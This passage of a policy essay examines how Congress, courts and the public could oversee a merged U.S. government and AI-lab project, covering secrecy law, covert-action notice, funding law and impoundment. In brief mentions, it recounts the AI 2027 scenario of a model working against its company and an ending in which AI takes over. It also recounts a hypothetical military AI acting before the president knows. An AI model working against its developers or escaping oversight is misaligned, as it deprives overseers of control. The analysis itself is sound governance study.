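
*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, describes a stronger committee. A fictional company, OpenBrain, leads the world in AI. After a leaked memo shows that OpenBrain's best model may be working against the company, the White House expands an existing contract to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. Later the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computers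 to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing from 20 to 50 percent. The companies' leaders don't sue, because they get places in the merged project. The committee now has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president.

The full committee must approve any change to the Spec, the document that contains the model's standing instructions. In the notes to the scenario, the AI Futures Project adds that orders the committee has formally approved outrank those of individual project leaders, which outrank everyone else's. All committee members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of everyone's interactions with the model, except for consumer data.

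The shared logs matter most, because they prevent any member from consulting the model in secret. By the 2028 election the model could be the best campaign adviser in the world, and the members support different candidates. They agree to give both major parties equal access, some on principle and all knowing that a colleague could go to the press.

This arrangement is fictional and the AI Futures Project doesn't recommend it, but it is a useful test because the committee nearly fails in several ways. The committee votes six to four to slow down when the model looks dangerous. In the scenario's other ending, two members vote differently, the committee decides six to four to continue, and AI eventually takes over. The committee also gets its authority from a contract rather than a statute, and the president only consults it before choosing the strategy toward China.

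Hamilton's complaint about councils applies here too. When voters ask who controls the AI, the vice president refers vaguely to a group of experts, and most people accept the answer. His opponent wants Congress in charge, and he replies that Congress is too slow. The AI Futures Project expects that the members would eventually have to give up their power or use it to end real democracy, and it finds both plausible.

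The president in the story can't simply take over the committee, largely because about half its members are executives he didn't appoint. They also run the company that has the weights and computers. If the state owned the project outright and its managers were federal officials, he could probably fire them all, and the committee would become another National Security Council. A committee can restrain a president only if some members keep their seats when they vote against him.

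The scenario also assumes that one company is far ahead. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies were close together at the start of 2026, and describes a future in which two rivals are only a month behind the leader. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that by July the group advised delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries.

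### A military or intelligence command

A military command would probably have the firmest day-to-day control. It knows how to guard secrets, and it could keep the weights and computers on its own bases. The president and the secretary of defense would outrank its commander, but most of what they knew about the system would come from the command.

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, imagines a military AI acting before the president knows about it. A foreign AI probes the controls of the eastern power grid at 3:47 a.m. Cyber Command's AI concludes that an attack is coming and uses authority that officials delegated in advance. Within three minutes it has disabled the foreign military's air defenses and damaged its communications, and the president learns of this only at breakfast.

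That president had full legal authority over the operation but took no part in it. Afterward, she could still fire the commander and withdraw the delegated authority. A command might therefore escape a president's control for one night, but doing so for a year would be much harder unless it also hid its actions.

### A model of the president

Rozenshtein's main concern is that the president would gain control, and that it would extend well beyond one project. He describes five mechanisms:

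- AI-enabled attacks could make emergency powers permanent.
- Automated surveillance could let the government enforce every law against everyone.
- AI-written messages could drown out the president's critics.
- National security agencies would create what the law professor Ashley Deeks calls a double black box, in which secrecy surrounds AI that is already hard to explain.
- AI trained on the president's preferences could steer every agency.

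The first four expand what a president can do, whereas the last gives him control over how the whole executive branch does it.

The executive branch has nearly three million employees in about 400 agencies. Rozenshtein thinks a president can follow 20 or 30 issues at most and must leave the rest to officials, who may misread his instructions, delay or not know what he wants. Harry Truman joked that Dwight Eisenhower would give orders as president, as he had in the army, and nothing would happen. Even if courts fully accepted the unitary executive theory, a president couldn't put it into practice.

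AI might let a president supervise far more agency decisions than he could review himself. Engineers would train a model on his speeches, orders and social media posts and keep updating it. Agencies would then run every memo, agenda and draft rule through the model to predict whether he would approve. It might compare a rule on wetland permits with his energy policy, or guidance on organic labels with his farm policy. Agencies would in effect have his opinion on thousands of questions he had never considered. To keep the model accurate, his staff would occasionally show him a few of its decisions and correct it where he disagreed.

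Rozenshtein argues that this doesn't require superhuman AI. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. It later used AI to judge from employees' accounts of their week whether their work was essential. Sorting replies is much easier than judging a wetlands rule, but current models can read a draft rule and compare it with a stated policy. It is less clear that they would decide as the president would.

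The president wouldn't learn much by checking a few decisions. Suppose the model makes a million decisions a year and he reviews ten a week, chosen at random. If he would reject 1 percent of all the decisions, 10,000 a year would go against his wishes and he would see about five of those. If one small office handled a thousandth of the decisions, there would be about a 60 percent chance that he saw none of its work all year. On many subjects, such as organic labels, he would also have no settled view to compare with the model's decision, so he would probably approve whatever it suggested as long as it sounded like him.

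The president's wishes would also conflict. He may have promised both cheap energy and clean rivers, and a wetlands rule may force a choice between them. A new post may contradict an earlier order, or a statute may forbid what he wants. The model's standing instructions would have to rank these sources, and whoever wrote the ranking would settle thousands of disputes in advance. The model might restrain the president if statutes ranked first, but it could treat a joke as policy if his posts did.

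The people who ran the model might gain more power than the president did. They would choose its training data, write the ranking and perhaps pick the decisions he reviewed. A chief of staff who wanted looser banking rules could adjust the model and tell every agency that this was what the president wanted. The president could fire an aide who did this, but only if he noticed. After Woodrow Wilson's stroke in 1919, his wife largely decided which matters reached him, and officials couldn't be sure whose answers they were getting. A model of the president could create the same uncertainty even when he was healthy.

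Rozenshtein means the idea partly as a criticism of the unitary executive theory. If winning an election entitles a president to control every executive decision, then a machine that copies the president's preferences should be the height of democratic accountability, which Rozenshtein thinks is absurd. Defenders of the theory could reply that Hamilton wanted a president who personally answered for what the government did. A president who blamed a bad rule on his model would be avoiding that responsibility, much as a governor could by blaming his council.

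The fifth mechanism therefore looks more effective for removing opposition than for carrying out the president's wishes in detail. With only a rough description of his views, a model can search millions of messages for officials who disagree with him. After *Slaughter*, he can fire many of the most senior ones without giving a reason.

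## Secrecy and what Congress, courts and the public could know

Firing an official for refusing an order has consequences for a president mainly because other people hear about it. In a secret program, Congress, judges and voters might never learn that anyone had refused. American law gives the executive branch several ways to keep secrets, and a merged project would probably use more than one.

### Classification and special access

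Presidents created the ordinary classification system. Franklin Roosevelt issued the first presidential classification order in 1940, relying on a 1938 statute about military installations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, nothing in that statute's history suggests that Congress expected such a system. The basic rules are now in *Executive Order 13526*, which Barack Obama signed in 2009 and a later president can rewrite.

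Under that order, an authorized official can classify information in one of eight categories, such as weapons systems, intelligence, or technology related to national security. The official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do. The information must also belong to the government, be under its control, or have been produced for it.

Most of a private lab's work can't be classified because it isn't produced for the government or under the government's control. OpenAI can guard its weights as a trade secret, but officials can't classify them just because the model is powerful. In a merged project, the lab would be building its best model for the government or under its control. Officials could then classify almost everything about the model, including its test results, its standing instructions and the list of people with access.

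To read classified material, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. Officials don't have to tell Congress when they classify something. The executive order on classification forbids classifying information to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment, and people who already have access can challenge a decision. Their final appeal goes to a panel of officials from six parts of the executive branch, but the president picks its chair and can change its rulings. People without access can also request a review, but they have to know enough about the material to identify it.

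A special access program limits classified material to people on an approved list, so a Top Secret clearance alone isn't enough to see it. Any of six senior officials can create such a program if they find that ordinary controls aren't enough. The six include the secretaries of defense and energy and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, who also chairs the Super Intelligence Force.

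Whom officials must tell about a secret program depends on the department. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the Pentagon must notify the armed services and appropriations committees and then wait 30 days before starting one. The secretary of defense can leave sensitive details out of some reports and give them only to each committee's chairman and senior minority member. A requirement to report each year on every program's cost and progress expired at the end of 2021.

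The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, has more freedom. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, its head can waive even the 30-day wait and inform only the committees' senior members. The department that housed a new AI program might therefore determine whether a full committee heard about it in advance. Committee members could protest, but neither statute gives them a vote.

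### Information that is born secret

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about how to make atomic weapons is secret from the moment it exists, without any official having to classify it. Lawyers therefore call it "born secret" or "born classified". The government decides only whether to release it. The rule also binds private people who have never worked for the government, as Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information*.

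Nobody has to notify Congress, but the people the rule restrains can object in court. In 1979 a federal judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the writer had pieced together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case about six months later, after similar information appeared elsewhere.

Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the born-secret rule could apply to AI. If people could extract bomb designs from a model's published weights, the weights themselves might be born secret. If a lab kept its weights private and could stop the model from revealing the designs, perhaps only answers containing the designs would be born secret. The Atomic Energy Act could thus let the government restrict a model that it did not build, own or control. But the act covers only nuclear information, so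 Congress would need to pass a new law to make superhuman AI born secret in general, and it would have to debate that law in public.

### Telling eight people

Using the AI against a foreign country could also trigger the rules for covert action, which cover operations meant to influence conditions abroad without revealing the American role. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) explains that the president must approve a covert action in a written finding and normally report it to both intelligence committees before it starts. In "extraordinary circumstances" he can limit the report to eight members of Congress: the two parties' leaders in each house and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. After 180 days he must show the finding to all the committees' members or explain why he still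 won't.

The president can also give Congress no advance notice, as long as he informs the full committees afterward in a "timely fashion". According to Erwin (2013), in *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, Congress took this to mean a few days, while President George H. W. Bush claimed a constitutional right to wait longer.

The eight members can't veto an operation. They can complain to the president, and Peter Hoekstra, a senior Republican on the House committee, said he once got a policy changed that way. They can also press colleagues to cut off funding, but a new operation usually starts with money from a reserve fund that Congress has already filled. Critics say that members who "cannot take notes" or consult a lawyer aren't really overseeing anything.

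In July 2003, after a briefing on the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance program, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and couldn't evaluate the program without help. He sealed a copy of the letter in the committee's secure offices and said nothing in public until a newspaper exposed the program more than two years later.

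That program may not even have qualified for such limited notice. Dennis Blair, then the nominee for director of national intelligence, told the Senate that neither it nor the CIA's interrogation program was a covert action, as Secrecy News pointed out. Training a model inside the United States isn't a covert action either, and the law exempts traditional military activities. Intelligence agencies must keep the committees informed of other significant activities, but each agency decides which of its own are significant enough to report.

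Courts usually know even less. Most judges learn of a secret program only when somebody sues, and the government can then invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of the case.

### The double black box

In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Ashley Deeks, a former legal adviser at the National Security Council, briefly explains her idea of one black box inside another. The outer box is classification, which hides what national security agencies do. The inner box is the AI, because even its builders generally can't trace how it reached a conclusion.

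Secrecy and the difficulty of understanding AI each undermine the usual way of dealing with the other. If an agency is secretive, Congress can send someone with a clearance to question officials until it's clear whether their account makes sense. If a public AI system is hard to understand, thousands of outside researchers can run it, look for failures and compare results. With secret AI, an official may honestly tell the cleared overseer that nobody knows why the system picked a particular target, and the researchers who could investigate don't have access to the system.

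People inside the government can also misunderstand its technology. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from Deeks's 2025 book, describes how the intelligence director's office once misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked and misinformed the court that supervised them. That case did not involve AI, but Deeks expects AI to shift power from government lawyers to engineers, who decide what a system prioritizes.

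In *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), a podcast interview with Alan Rozenshtein, Deeks describes an experiment that shows how much programmers' choices matter when they turn law into code. Researchers divided 52 programmers into three groups and had them write software to enforce a speed limit. One group followed the letter of the law, one its intent, and one a detailed specification. Given the same driving data, the three groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets. The programmers had to decide, for example, whether three seconds of speeding was an offense and whether bad weather mattered. An official who assures Congress that an AI follows surveillance law is vouching for many such choices, about rules much vaguer than a speed limit.

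Rozenshtein objected that people are black boxes too. Officials often give false reasons for what they did, sometimes without knowing it, whereas engineers can train a model directly. They can also give a model the same test a thousand times, which is impossible with an official. This is a good answer to worries that the model itself is opaque, but it helps Congress only if someone working for Congress can run the tests.

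### A model the committee cannot run

Suppose a merged project keeps its best model classified and the lab's public models are 18 months behind. The project's director tells the Senate Intelligence Committee that the model won't spy on Americans without a warrant, and that it refused to do so in all 1,000 tests. The committee's staff have clearances but can't use the model.

Even if the tests were honest, 1,000 refusals in a row are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent, at a 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, an official who tried the same unlawful request in 1,000 different wordings would have about a 95 percent chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts were independent. The project could also change the model's standing instructions the day after the hearing.

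The committee could hire outside experts to test the lab's public model, but the classified model would be a different system. The committee would learn little about it from a pass, and the director could dismiss a failure by saying that the new model had fixed the problem. Even a model that began as a public product could become closed to outside testers. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan to train copies of commercial models on material such as surveillance reports, which would put secrets into the weights.

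Trump's order of June 2, 2026 created a much milder version of this problem. According to the text the White House published, he told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Labs can choose to give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The order doesn't mention reporting to Congress. But outsiders can still test a model once the lab releases it, so the committee's position would become serious only if the best models stayed secret.

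The example supports Deeks, but the committee's trouble comes more from its lack of access than from the difficulty of understanding how AI works. Ten engineers with security clearances, their own tests and enough computing power could learn a lot about the model's behavior without knowing how it works internally. They would need to confirm that they were testing the version in use, and to test it again after every change. The executive would have to allow this, or Congress would have to make the project's funding conditional on it.

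### Deeks's remedies

Deeks proposes a law modeled on the one for covert action. The president would have to personally approve high-risk uses of national security AI, on the advice of several agencies and their lawyers, and then notify Congress. A signature wouldn't restrain a president who wanted to misuse the system, but it would create a record and make it harder for him to blame the AI.

Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, points out that covert-action notices are meant for separate operations that someone can list, whereas an AI system that helps command a battlefield may run all day and night. Congress would have to decide which of the system's many outputs deserved a notice, and its staff might not have the expertise to evaluate them.

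Deeks proposes a joint congressional committee on AI with a permanent expert staff, which would give Congress more expertise. Congress had a similar committee for atomic energy from 1946 to 1977, and the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". It became one of the most powerful committees in Congress, though critics thought it too favorable to the industry it oversaw. The committee is probably the best evidence that legislators can supervise a secret technology if they have the staff and the legal right to know about it.

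She also suggests that committees regularly ask officials how a system explained its choices, which would encourage agencies to buy systems that can provide explanations. But she admits that a model's explanation may be plausible but false. Her less conventional checks include foreign allies, who see some American secrets and can refuse to cooperate, and technology companies. Fusion would largely remove the companies as a check, and Patel already doubts that they would resist agencies they want as customers.

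Patel would add more disclosure. Congress has required the government to review important opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for release, and the published versions, though heavily redacted, have let outsiders judge whether some surveillance programs were legal. Agencies could probably reveal more about their AI than they say they can.

Deeks concedes that both parties' fear of losing to China could stop Congress from acting. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) reports that Deeks expects only small steps unless there is a major crisis.

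### What secrecy protects

A foreign government that stole a superhuman model's weights could run the model itself if it had enough computers. Chessen and Martell oppose a secret national project but also want protection against theft for models that could each cost $100 billion to train by 2027.

Secrecy has protected dangerous technology before. In 1940 physicists in the United States withheld a paper showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had in sufficient quantity. Quist notes that the German program might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. The American physicists withheld the paper voluntarily, before the Army took over the work and imposed much stricter rules.

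The Army kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress more successfully than from the Soviet Union. Most members knew nothing about the bomb until Hiroshima, and the few leaders who knew of its hidden wartime appropriations kept the secret. Meanwhile, spies at Los Alamos were sending details of the design to Moscow.

The risk of theft is a strong reason to hide the weights but a weaker one to hide how officials use them. A committee could read the standing instructions and activity logs without a copy of the model. Some of this material would help an attacker, since a list of failed safety tests shows ways to break the system. But the intelligence committees have handled other dangerous secrets for decades, and Rockefeller kept his secret even though it alarmed him.

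### How long exposure takes

Some secret programs become public. In January 1975, after *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War, the Senate set up an investigating committee under Frank Church of Idaho. The Church Committee spent about 15 months reviewing the intelligence agencies' records and published thousands of pages. Congress then created the permanent intelligence committees and the surveillance court, so much of today's oversight exists because earlier secrets leaked.

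But the exposures came late. The National Security Agency and its predecessors collected copies of Americans' international telegrams for 30 years before the Church Committee revealed it. The FBI's campaign to disrupt domestic political groups ran for 15 years, until burglars stole files from an FBI office in 1971 and mailed them to newspapers. The government began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in 2001, and Edward Snowden's documents confirmed it in 2013. The warrantless surveillance that worried Rockefeller came out after only four years, but George W. Bush won re-election in that time.

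Nobody can count the secret programs that were never exposed, so these cases probably make exposure look faster than it is. They also come from a time when secret work needed many people. Deeks thinks AI will make leaks less effective as a check, and some arithmetic suggests why. Suppose each person who knows about an abuse has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it in any year. If 1,000 people know, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will reveal it within a year. If AI does most of the work and only 20 people know, the chance is 2 percent, and it would take about 35 years to reach 50 percent.

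## Congressional control of funding

Even a secret program costs money, and only Congress can grant public money. James Madison called this power of the purse the "most complete and effectual weapon" a constitution could give to the people's representatives. It restrains a president only if he needs the money Congress controls, and a lab with its own customers and investors could give him another source.

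### What the spending laws forbid

The Constitution's Appropriations Clause bars the government from spending money that Congress has not appropriated. Each appropriation lets an agency spend a set amount for a set purpose, and most of those Congress debates each year expire after about a year. A president who wants to keep a program going therefore has to keep asking Congress for money.

The Antideficiency Act forbids federal officials to spend, or commit to spend, more than Congress has appropriated. It also forbids them to accept volunteer work from people who may expect payment later, which is why many federal employees stay home during a government shutdown. Breaking the act can be a crime, but the Justice Department would have to prosecute, and it has apparently never done so.

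The Miscellaneous Receipts Act of 1849 stops agencies from raising money of their own. Unless another law makes an exception, an official who receives money for the government must deposit it in the Treasury, and nobody can then spend it without an appropriation. The government has read this rule strictly. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that undercover FBI agents had to hand over even their winnings from an illegal card game (Price 2026, *Public Functions and Private Resources*). Congress later changed the law to let the FBI use such money to pay for its operations.

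The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits when a president can refuse or delay spending money that Congress has appropriated, which is called impoundment. The president can ask Congress to cancel an appropriation and withhold the money for 45 days while it decides. If Congress hasn't passed a bill canceling the appropriation by then, the president must release the money. The president can also delay spending for a few practical reasons, but not because he dislikes the program.

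The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, investigates violations of all these laws. Its head, the comptroller general, can sue to release impounded money, and the president can't fire him. But GAO can't order an agency to do anything. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (Bagenstos, 2026) explains that agencies mostly obeyed because they feared the congressional appropriations committees, which could cut their budgets the next year. Courts played a small part because it is often hard to find anyone with a legal right to sue. *Taking Appropriations Seriously* (Metzger, 2021) had warned that the executive branch could violate these laws "with minimal legal consequences".

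### How Congress paid for the atomic bomb

Franklin Roosevelt approved full-scale work on the atomic bomb on December 28, 1942, based on a report that itemized about $500 million in costs. The project eventually cost more than $2 billion, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Congress appropriated most of that money without knowing what it was for.

Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, wrote in his February 1945 *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* that the Manhattan Project's money came from the budget of the Army Corps of Engineers and from a War Department account called "Expediting Production". When the department needed more, he and General George Marshall told a House subcommittee in closed sessions that a secret project explained the large requests.

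In February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told House Speaker Sam Rayburn and both parties' House leaders about the atomic bomb. Senate leaders heard about it in June. Congress authorized $800 million for the Manhattan Project that year, in an innocuous clause whose purpose only eight legislators knew, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*.

The other members could see that a large project was under way. About 120,000 people worked at the sites, and constituents complained of waste. Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee on wartime spending, wanted to inspect the plant in Washington State, but the War Department turned his committee away. Stimson persuaded him to drop the matter, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

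Albert Engel, a Republican on the House military appropriations subcommittee, was harder to dissuade. In February 1945 he threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson met him and two colleagues and told them he himself did not know the nature of the project. By then the project had spent $1.2 billion. That week the House was due to debate a bill that included money the project needed, so Patterson recommended showing Engel roughly what the Army had spent on land, housing and roads. He also suggested letting four members of Congress tour the main sites.

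Congress's control of funding was therefore a weak check, but it had some effect. Because the Army needed a vote, one stubborn congressman, Engel, could get a meeting and some figures from a very secretive department, though he couldn't find out what the project was making.

### Paying for a policy Congress had banned

In the 1980s, Ronald Reagan's aides funded the Contras, a rebel group fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, without asking Congress for a vote. Congress had forbidden government support for the group through the Boland Amendment, a recurring provision in its spending bills. National Security Council staff then raised money for the rebels from foreign governments and private donors. They also secretly sold weapons to Iran, hoping to help free American hostages in Lebanon, and sent some of the proceeds to the Contras.

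The money went through the Enterprise, a group of nominally private companies that the officials controlled. They reasoned that the Boland Amendment restricted only appropriated funds. According to the congressional committees that investigated in 1987, the Enterprise took in nearly $48 million.

The committees rejected the officials' reasoning. They wrote that if it were right, a president whom Congress had refused funding could "raise money from private sources or third countries for armies". They accepted that Reagan could urge other countries to give to the Contras directly, but not that his staff could control the money. Juries convicted Oliver North and John Poindexter, two of the main figures, but appeals courts overturned the convictions because their immunized testimony to Congress might have tainted the trials.

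Iran–Contra established a fairly clear principle, but the spending laws did not expose the scheme. It came out in late 1986, after Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane and a Lebanese magazine reported the arms sales.

### A lab with its own money

The Enterprise was tiny compared with a frontier lab. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune. Fortune also reported that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of combined capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centers. The upper figure is nearly 25 times the cost of the whole Manhattan Project, which was about $30 billion in today's money at Statecraft's conversion rate.

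The gap is smaller after adjusting for economic growth. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of national output a year during the war, and the same share today would be roughly $125 billion a year. OpenAI couldn't pay that much out of revenue, but the four larger companies plan to spend about six times as much.

A president who merged the government with a lab might get a superhuman system without asking Congress to pay for it, though this would be legally doubtful. Price distinguishes presidential powers that need no resources, such as granting a pardon, from those that do, such as waging war and enforcing the law. Congress can limit the second group by limiting the resources, and he argues that private money or property becomes subject to the same limits once the president controls it. In 1877, after Congress had adjourned without funding the Army beyond June, President Rutherford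 Hayes asked whether private contributions could pay the soldiers, and his attorney general essentially said no.

In Price's view, a complete merger of government and lab would strengthen Congress's legal claim. If officials decide what a lab's best model does, the model's computing time looks like a government resource, regardless of who pays for it. If the government owned the lab, the lab's subscription income would have to go to the Treasury, so a nationalized lab could depend on Congress more than a private lab under government direction would. But Congress could give up its control over funding. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld a law that lets the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw money from the Federal Reserve without a yearly vote in Congress. If Congress passed a similar law for an AI project, a later Congress would need the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses,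 to repeal it.

The law on free services leaves a wider gap. Both the executive branch and GAO read the Antideficiency Act as allowing free work if the provider waives payment and no other law forbids it. Price reports that several major law firms gave the Commerce Department free services after the Trump administration threatened their business. The administration also apparently accepted a private donation for military salaries during a shutdown, and it used tariff threats to get Japan to pledge $550 billion in investments that the president would direct. A lab could similarly offer the government free use of its model.

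A lab's funds are also limited. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company needs investors, who may object if it gives away computing power that customers would pay for. They would object less if the government offered something valuable in return.

### One project financed three ways

Suppose the Pentagon wants an AI system for cyber operations that costs $20 billion a year to build and run.

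If Congress appropriated the full amount, either house could still end the project by refusing to approve the next year's funding. Congress could also appropriate $15 billion and release the rest only after its own engineers had tested the model. Refusal would be politically hard if the same bill also paid the troops. The president might also look for funds elsewhere, though few accounts have $20 billion to spare. During one shutdown, the Trump administration paid airport screeners with money meant for border security, according to Democracy Journal's *Revive Congress's Fiscal Watchdog*.

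Alternatively, the Pentagon could sign a procurement contract that gave it first claim on a lab's model for $4 billion a year. The lab would pay the other $16 billion from sales and investment. Congress could cut the $4 billion and forbid the department to renew the contract, but the lab would keep its weights, computers and staff. The Antideficiency Act would bar the lab from continuing to serve the Pentagon in the hope of back pay. The Pentagon might instead move money from another account, which is much easier to do for $4 billion than for $20 billion. In 2019 Congress appropriated $1.375 billion for a wall on the Mexican border, and Trump moved to take about $6.7 billion more from three other sources. GAO found that one of the transfers, worth $2.5 billion, was legal, though a federal appeals court disagreed.

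Or the lab could pay the whole $20 billion and let officials use the system for free. In exchange, the administration would speed up permits for the lab's power plants, exempt its imported chips from tariffs and drop an antitrust case. The government could also use its position as a shareholder, since it already owns stakes in 40 companies, according to Klaassen's *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (2026).

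With this last arrangement, the project could continue even if Congress gave it no money. The closest precedent against the arrangement is a 1984 case about buses at Dulles airport, near Washington. The Federal Aviation Administration had waived some landing fees for airlines that paid into a trust fund, which then bought the buses. A federal appeals court ruled that the money belonged to the Treasury. The case differs because the airlines would otherwise have owed those fees to the government, whereas a lab doesn't owe the government a fixed sum for a quick permit.

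Congress could still restrict the officials who used the system, because appropriations fund their salaries, offices and secure networks. It could forbid them to spend any of that money on operating the lab's model. Since fiscal 2015 it has used a similar provision to stop the Justice Department from interfering with state medical marijuana laws, and in 2016 a federal appeals court let defendants rely on it to challenge their prosecutions. Congress could also take away the president's discretion over the permits and tariffs.

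Each of these steps requires a new law, which the president can veto. Congress can stop a project it pays for by doing nothing, but a project that a company pays for continues unless Congress acts, probably with the two-thirds of both houses needed to override a veto. Company financing therefore weakens congressional control more than one would expect from the dollar amounts.

### Money the president won't spend

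Congress might fund an AI project on the condition that the government also pays for independent testers. This works only if the president spends both sums, and Trump has repeatedly refused to spend money that Congress appropriated.

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to pause foreign development aid and spending under two large climate and infrastructure laws. A week later, the White House budget office told agencies to suspend most grants and other financial assistance. The office withdrew the memo two days later, but the press secretary said the freeze was still in force. Two courts blocked the freeze. Russell Vought, the budget director, maintains that the Impoundment Control Act is unconstitutional.

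GAO found that the administration had broken the act by withholding money for infrastructure, libraries and museums, and the preschool program Head Start, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags ICA Violations, Remains Undecided on Lawsuits*. The Energy Department had committed 17 percent of a year's money for energy improvements in schools and paid out none of it, according to GAO findings quoted by Senator Murray's office in *Government Watchdog Finds Trump Has Illegally Impounded Funding for 4th Time*. But GAO cleared an Interior Department program that had stopped payments for about a month, partly because officials had restarted them and missed no legal deadline, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Latest Round of Impoundment Decisions Shows the Importance of the GAO*. The comptroller general told Congress in February 2025 that he was preparing for a possible lawsuit, but he hadn't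 filed one months later, after three findings against the administration.

In August 2025 Trump used a maneuver called a pocket rescission. He asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before the end of the 45 days Congress has to consider such a request. A federal judge ordered the administration to commit about $10.5 billion of expiring aid, including $4 billion that Trump had proposed to cancel, according to the Supreme Court's order in *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (2025). On September 26 the Supreme Court let the administration withhold the $4 billion while the case continued, and the money expired four days later.

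The Supreme Court's order gave heavy weight to the president's authority over foreign affairs, and it wasn't a final ruling on pocket rescissions. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, wanted the lower courts to consider the question first, as Howe (2025) reported in *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to withhold billions in foreign-aid funding*. The lower courts have disagreed about who can sue. In August 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington held that aid recipients couldn't, but two weeks later it amended its opinion to leave open some claims.

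Trump tried the maneuver on domestic programs on September 25, 2026, when the fiscal year had five days left and the House was away until after the elections. He proposed canceling about $810 million from 11 accounts, including health and education programs, according to Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026). Four days later, GAO concluded in its *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) that he had to release the money before it expired. Senate Republican leader John Thune told the Associated Press that he expected the courts to make the final decision, according to Freking's *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* (2026).

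A pocket rescission works only on money that is about to expire, so Congress could protect an AI testing office from one by giving it funds with no end date. A president could still delay the payments or cancel the office's contracts. Bagenstos notes that the Supreme Court has increasingly sent people with canceled grants to the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award damages but usually takes years, so a lab that needed to test a model in 2027 might not receive damages until 2030, too late to help with the test.

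### Which party holds Congress

The framers expected members of Congress to defend the powers of Congress because their own importance depended on those powers. The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that political parties undid this plan almost from the start. A representative who belongs to the president's party usually gains more from the president's success than from a stronger Congress. Congress therefore checks presidents mainly when the other party controls at least one house.

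The impoundment disputes mostly support doubts that Congress would use its control of funding to check the president. Republicans controlled both houses in 2025 and 2026, and Bagenstos describes the appropriations committees as largely passive. Democrats proposed binding limits on withholding funds but couldn't get enough Republican votes, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Must Enact Strong Guardrails for 2027 in Spending Bills* (2026). The milder measures that passed, some of them only requests, often had no effect.

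But Republicans did not always side with the president. In August 2026 Republican senators overwhelmingly backed a bill to temporarily stop political appointees from steering grants toward the president's agenda, as Boggioni (2026) reported in *Trump admin 'power struggle' prompts bitter attacks from fuming GOP lawmakers*. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican, told Vought that he had no authority to impound funds. Tom Cole, the Republican chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, said his reaction to another pocket rescission would depend on what it cut. Members seem most willing to oppose their own president when he takes money from programs they care about. A company-funded AI project would take nothing from those programs, so it might provoke less resistance.

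In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. They will have at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*) and 258 of the 435 House seats (Singh, 2026, *A Third Impeachment?*). From January 2027 they can refuse to fund an AI project, demand testing as a condition of funding and call members of the Super Intelligence Force to testify. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so they would need 32 Republican representatives and as many as 13 Republican senators.

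The election therefore gives Congress much more power over a project that needs appropriations than over one that doesn't. It may also give the president a reason to prefer company money, much as the Boland Amendment led Reagan's aides to look for other sources of money. The subpoena may be the Democrats' most useful new power against a company-funded project. A lab's contracts, computing records and emails with officials could show what it was giving the government and what it got in return. But the administration could classify some of those records. If the lab defied a subpoena, Congress would normally have to ask the president's Justice Department to prosecute.

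## Emergency powers

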